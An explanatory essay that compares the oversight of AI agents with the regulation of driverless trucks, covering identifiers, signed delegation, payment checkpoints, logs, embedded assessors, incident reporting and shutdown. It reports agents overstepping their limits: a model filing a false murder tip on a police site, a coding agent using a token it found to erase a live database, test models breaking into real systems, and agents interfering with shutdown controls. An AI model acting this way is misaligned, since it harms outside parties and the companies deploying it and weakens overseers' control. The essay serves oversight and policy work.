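Most of the conditions hold even if the model behaves badly. The last two depend at least partly on its judgement, so an examiner should spend most of the testing time on those two. Stopping can also cause harm, as when a driverless truck has to make its safe stop in a traffic lane. If the agent halts while a carrier is waiting for a pick-up address, the truck may leave empty, so the shipper needs a clerk who can take over quickly.

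This would be a Level 4 agent under Feng and colleagues' scheme, because it works alone within its limits and asks the clerk about anything beyond them. If one load in 20 needs attention, the clerk will get two requests on a full day of 40 loads and can look at each properly. If the clerk had to approve all 40, they would probably be approving them without checking by the second week.

Suppose the shipper's clerks paid 20,000 invoices last year and got 60 wrong, an error rate of 0.3 per cent. By the rule of three, 1,000 payments without a mistake would show that the agent does no worse. At 40 payments a day, that would take 25 working days, while a truck fleet may need years to show the same for fatal crashes. An agent with one-third of the clerks' error rate would still have only a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 payments, so the shipper might prefer a longer trial that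 allows a few.

The conditions limit what the shipper pays for transport but not the value of the cargo. A thief who took over an approved carrier's email account could accept a load of electronics, collect it and disappear. The payment limit would save the shipper $5,000 but would not prevent the loss of $200,000 of goods. The shipper could also limit the value of the cargo and have a clerk phone the carrier before releasing any load above that limit.

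An agent that usually makes fewer errors than clerks could still make more over a year if many shippers used it, because one faulty update could affect every copy. If 500 shippers of this size used the agent, it would make 20,000 payments a day, or 5 million in a year of 250 working days. Clerks would get 15,000 of those wrong, and an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would get 5,000 wrong. But if a faulty update made every copy pay the wrong amount for a single day, the agent's total for the year would rise to about 25,000. A trial at any one shipper could not reveal that risk. Whoever approved the agent for all 500 could require updates to reach a few shippers at a time.

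The approval would also depend on the agent keeping the same tools it had when it was examined. If the shipper later gave it a web browser to look up road closures, the agent could fill in forms on a carrier's website or a public load board and agree to a price. That deal would bypass the booking system and its limits on carriers, price and volume. Under Feng and colleagues' rules, the new tool would void the certificate until the developer had the agent examined again.

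## Identifying, inspecting and stopping AI agents in use

Approval covers an agent only as it was when tested. Trucks also change in use, so officers keep inspecting them for years after the manufacturer certifies them. Each part of this continuing oversight has a counterpart for AI agents, but most are voluntary and cover only a few companies.

| Trucking arrangement | Nearest counterpart for agents | How far it exists in late 2026 |
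|---|---|---|
| Carrier's registration number | Identifier that leads to an accountable company or person | Research designs and a draft federal project, but no public register |
| Signal that the driving system is engaged | Signed web requests | Voluntary protocols, mostly for payments |
| Recording device | Activity logs | Developers keep them and mostly search them themselves |
| Enhanced inspection in the carrier's yard | Outside assessors inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement |
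| Crash reports | Incident reports | State laws for the gravest cases, and a planned federal system |
| Out-of-service order | Revoked keys, accounts or model access | Companies can do it, but no inspector can order it on the spot |

### A false tip and a deleted database

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form as someone who might know about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

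Philadelphia police learned that an Anthropic AI model had sent them a false homicide tip only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The authorities criticised the delay, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That is fair for Philadelphia, but partly by luck, because the website had recorded the tip as spam and it never reached a detective.

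The second incident occurred in late April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent from the software company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential problem. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage volume holding the live database. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the backups were close to the live data.

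The Philadelphia police had no dealings with Anthropic's agent until the agent wrote to them, whereas PocketOS had given its agent access. A safeguard that would have prevented one incident might therefore not have prevented the other.

### How an agent proves who sent it

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, much as an aircraft's identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to facts about the type. By contrast, a carrier keeps the same federal number for years. If the freight agent in the earlier example ran a new instance for each load, 500 shippers each booking 40 loads a day would need 20,000 identifiers daily, so software would have to issue them.

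An identifier alone doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. The method resembles how people already let a calendar application read their appointments.

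The check uses a pair of linked keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature but not forge one. If the freight agent booked a truck on a carrier's website, the process could work as follows.

1. The agent's builder registers with an issuer, which confirms that the company exists and publishes its public key at a known web address.
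2. The shipper's clerk logs in and approves a permission for the agent to book dry freight at up to $5,000 a load until six that evening. The shipper's own system signs this permission, which engineers call a token.
3. For each request, the software around the model attaches the identifier and the token. It then signs the destination, the time and a random number that it will never use again. The model itself never sees the private key.
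4. The carrier's website fetches the public keys and checks both signatures. It also confirms that the request is recent, that the random number is new and that nobody has revoked the key or the token.
5. The website compares the request with the permission. It accepts a booking for $2,400 and refuses one for $6,000.

Most of the parts needed already exist. Websites have had a common standard for signing requests since 2024, and the token in step 2 can use OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "log in with" buttons. In February the US standards agency, NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper about adapting such tools to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would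 also examine how to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the permission. The project is groundwork for a demonstration and imposes no requirements.

The signature proves who sent a request but not whether the request is wise. PocketOS's cloud provider received a genuine token, and it would presumably have accepted a genuine identifier too. The fifth step could have saved the database if the company had limited that token to tasks that did not include deleting storage.

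A stolen token can also be used until it expires if the website doesn't check for revocation. At one request a second, a thief could send 3,600 requests with a token that lasts an hour. The website can avoid this by asking the issuer about every request, but then the issuer learns every site the agent visits. Shorter tokens are a reasonable compromise, since software can easily renew one every five minutes.

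Websites must also decide which issuers to trust. If an issuer registers names without checking them, its signatures can be valid but useless for tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Agents that carry no mark

A truck has to use public roads, carry a number plate and stop for fuel, so the police will eventually come across it. An agent can run on a laptop or on a rented server in another country, and nothing forces it to sign its requests. Websites normally treat an unsigned visitor as a person using a browser. CVSA made the same choice for trucks, treating any truck that sends no signal as one with a human driver. But an officer who stops such a truck can see that the cab is empty. A website cannot make a similar check, which is how a tip line came to record a language model as a possible witness.

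The website could demand proof that each visitor is human. For a murder tip line, that would probably do more damage than the false tip did, because witnesses who fear reprisals want to stay anonymous. A safer option would be to turn away only agents that identify themselves, which would require nothing new of people. That would have stopped Claude's tip if Anthropic had signed its test traffic.

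Nobody keeps a public register of agents either. FMCSA knows how many trucks each carrier says it runs, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no clear answers to basic questions such as who develops the most influential agents and where they are used. The index documents 30 widely used agents, including their autonomy, safety and interactions with other systems. This is useful for comparing products, but it would not let a police force trace one web form.

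*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an unmarked agent without registering every agent. Whoever is dealing with the agent places a *canary*, a distinctive piece of text, in the content it reads. The agent's supplier then searches its records for that text to find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost every time when nobody was trying to avoid detection, and a more elaborate kind still worked when people were trying to avoid it. The method needs a supplier that keeps records and agrees to search them, so it would work well for agents from large companies but poorly for models people run at home.

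Websites can block marked agents more easily than unmarked ones, so marked agents also need some advantage. Otherwise, the companies most willing to identify their agents would be turned away most often. Truck developers accept the status signal because a truck that sends it can skip the weigh station. A website could likewise offer signed agents higher transaction limits or faster service.

### Checkpoints for money, accounts and computing

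Driverless trucks need roads, and most useful AI agents need something that another company controls, such as a payment system, an account or a server. *IDs for AI Systems* considers identifiers most warranted where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for shared protocols outside the agents, comparing them to HTTPS, which secures web connections. These protocols would attribute actions to somebody, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm.

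Payment firms have gone furthest. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three industry protocols. Visa's authenticates agents to merchants, and one from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe standardises the checkout. Google's turns the user's approval into a signed *mandate* tied to a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details. If the clerk approves $2,400 for a load and the price changes to $2,900 before payment, the hashes no longer match and the payment firm can refuse.

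*Provable Authority* adds a protocol that checks an agent's authority against the same company records that govern human staff. Before each transaction, it reserves the amount against a single-payment limit and a running total, and only then issues a single-use credential. If an agent tried to pay the false $20,000 invoice in four parts of $5,000, a limit of $10,000 a day to any one payee would block the third payment. Because the system reserves the money first, two copies of the agent could not both spend the last $5,000 of that limit at the same moment.

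Cloud hosts could do something similar for destructive commands. A host that waited a day before erasing a volume, or asked a named person to confirm, would have given PocketOS time to notice. Such a delay would cause little inconvenience, since few businesses urgently need to delete a live database.

Checkpoints like these don't cover agents that only send messages. The form in Philadelphia cost nothing and needed no account, so Claude reached the police without going through a payment firm. Email and public forms are also where strangers are most likely to encounter an agent without having agreed to it. There, the recipient has to do the checking, unless the developer blocks the agent from submitting forms.

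Privacy is the main objection to these measures. A freight booking reveals little personal information, but people also use agents to arrange medical appointments and read personal mail. If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records into a profile of its user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) compares identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, including versions of each that collect more or less data, and discusses their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

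One compromise would be to identify agents the way number plates identify vehicles. Anyone can read a plate, but the state that issued it controls access to the owner's name. An agent could use a different identifier on each website, and the issuer would keep the link to the user and disclose it only when the law requires. That list of links would be very sensitive, and Google and OpenAI, which wrote two of the payment protocols, also sell agents, so there is good reason not to let a single company issue all the identifiers. Requiring identifiers only from agents that spend money, sign contracts or contact strangers would keep most private use off the list.

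### Logs and the cost of searching them

California requires an automated truck to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but an AI agent can keep far more. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which makes them easier to follow in some respects than human agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses logs partly because some harms appear late or arise from several agents together, so they would not be visible from any single website.

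Keeping a log is much easier than finding the entry that matters, as Anthropic found this summer. Between April and July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet.

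Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched transcripts for incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

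Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 380 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. But Anthropic's model was checking Anthropic's own models, which is uncomfortably like a carrier inspecting its own trucks. Outsiders could test the reviewing model by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it found. Current monitoring of AI agents is imperfect, and a measured miss rate would help people judge how much to rely on it.

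A second record held by someone else would also help. Officers can compare the weight a carrier uploads with the weight that road sensors measure, and the receipts returned by Google's payment protocol could be used to check an agent's log in the same way. If the log showed 40 payments for one day and the payment firm had receipts for 41, the company would know to examine that day.

Logs would not have prevented either incident, though they would explain both. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's own records probably showed only that somebody had used a valid token. Investigators would need the agent's log to establish that no person had given the command. In Philadelphia, Anthropic could have found the tip long before October, and the police also had it in their records, but neither was looking for it.

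### Assessors inside the companies

In CVSA's programme, the carrier's own employees examine the truck before it leaves the yard. By contrast, the two AI companies furthest along with inspection at the source have let in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, METR went further with a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

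In October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six members of METR's staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
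| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, have legal authority to make a bank change its practices, while METR's staff are there by Anthropic's agreement and can only report what they find.

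Letting a company redact a report about itself can be acceptable, because assessors will see trade secrets and security weaknesses that nobody should publish. Readers mainly need to know whether the missing parts would change their view. METR stated in its spring report that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Both companies could include a similar statement in every report.

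Some evidence suggests that outsiders change what a company finds, since Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in while preparing files for METR. An assessor might also have questioned a test that let a model fill in forms on random live websites. Assessors at Anthropic would not have helped PocketOS, because they don't examine how a small software company stores its tokens. Federal truck inspectors, by contrast, can reach the carrier more easily than the developer.

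Assessors need oversight too. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had acted without permission against real people and organisations. KRDO, an American television station, reported that this happened in 10 runs and that the institute had seen no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to its Mythos 5 model, out of 43. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

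According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It isn't yet clear whether these auditors will see as much as METR's staff do.

### Reporting incidents

A company whose driverless truck is in a serious crash has five days to report it to NHTSA. For AI, California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's deadline is shorter than the one for trucks, but it applies to a much narrower range of events. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, theft of a model that leads to injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.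 It does not cover a false murder tip or the loss of a small software company's database.

In October the federal government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, but did so without writing a rule. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the instruction to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its 120 days run out in mid-February, and until then it is hard to say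 what would happen to a company that failed to report a problem.

Public counts of incidents are therefore unreliable. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, and that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. OpenAI's disclosure covers only one kind of mistake but exceeds the database's total. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 of its cases from Anthropic's own documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's total may be high mainly because it publishes more. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or noticed.

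Truck crashes are easier to count than AI agents' mistakes because the other driver, and usually the police, know about them. The developer may be the only one able to discover an agent's mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that reporting duties, including those in the EU's AI Act, begin only when a company knows of an incident. A company that never searches its logs would have nothing to report, so its record would look better than Anthropic's.

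A better rule would require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. It could make them search their logs at fixed intervals for actions that reached people or systems outside the agreed task, then tell those affected within a few days. Developers should also publish how many tasks their agents completed. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether 53 bad uploads is a high rate or a very low one, just as Aurora's crash count means little without the number of miles its trucks drove.

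### Ordering an agent out of service

An out-of-service order stops one truck and leaves the rest of the fleet running. Several companies can stop an agent, but each controls a different part of it, and some would stop much else along with it. For the freight agent, the options would be roughly as follows.

| Who acts | What it withdraws | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| The shipper | The agent's permission to book and pay | A clerk has to take over that shipper's loads |
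| A payment firm | The ability to pay | The agent may go on booking trucks it cannot pay for |
| A cloud host | The server | Everything else on the server stops |
| The company that supplies the model | The builder's access to the model | All 500 shippers lose the agent at once |

Stopping only the misused agent is usually better, since halting 500 shippers over one misused account would strand thousands of loads. Doing so requires identifiers that distinguish one shipper's agent from another's, which is a practical reason to issue them to individual agent instances as well as to companies.

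Stopping quickly matters more for AI agents than for trucks. The 500 shippers' agents make 20,000 payments in an eight-hour day, or 2,500 an hour. If a faulty update made every payment wrong and the agents' tokens lasted an hour, about 2,500 wrong payments could go out after the order to stop. With five-minute tokens, about 200 could. The switch also has to be outside the agent, in the payment system or the host, because the incidents in the Vienna database include agents interfering with shutdown controls.

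There is no agreed list of faults that should stop an agent, like the one CVSA has for trucks. Such a list might start with using a credential that no one gave the agent, making payments it wasn't authorized to make, and making a false statement to a public authority. An order to stop an agent would go to a company, as it does for a truck. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the task force, has refused to treat agents as independent actors.

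Such an order would only have prevented a repeat at PocketOS and the Philadelphia police, since each agent did its damage in a single step. Anthropic imposed a similar restriction on itself when it cut live web access in its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Deciding when an agent may return to use is harder. A mechanic can show an officer a truck's new brake hose. Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but an inspector would need a great many trials to confirm that the change had worked. A block on submitting forms is easier to check, because the inspector can try to submit one.
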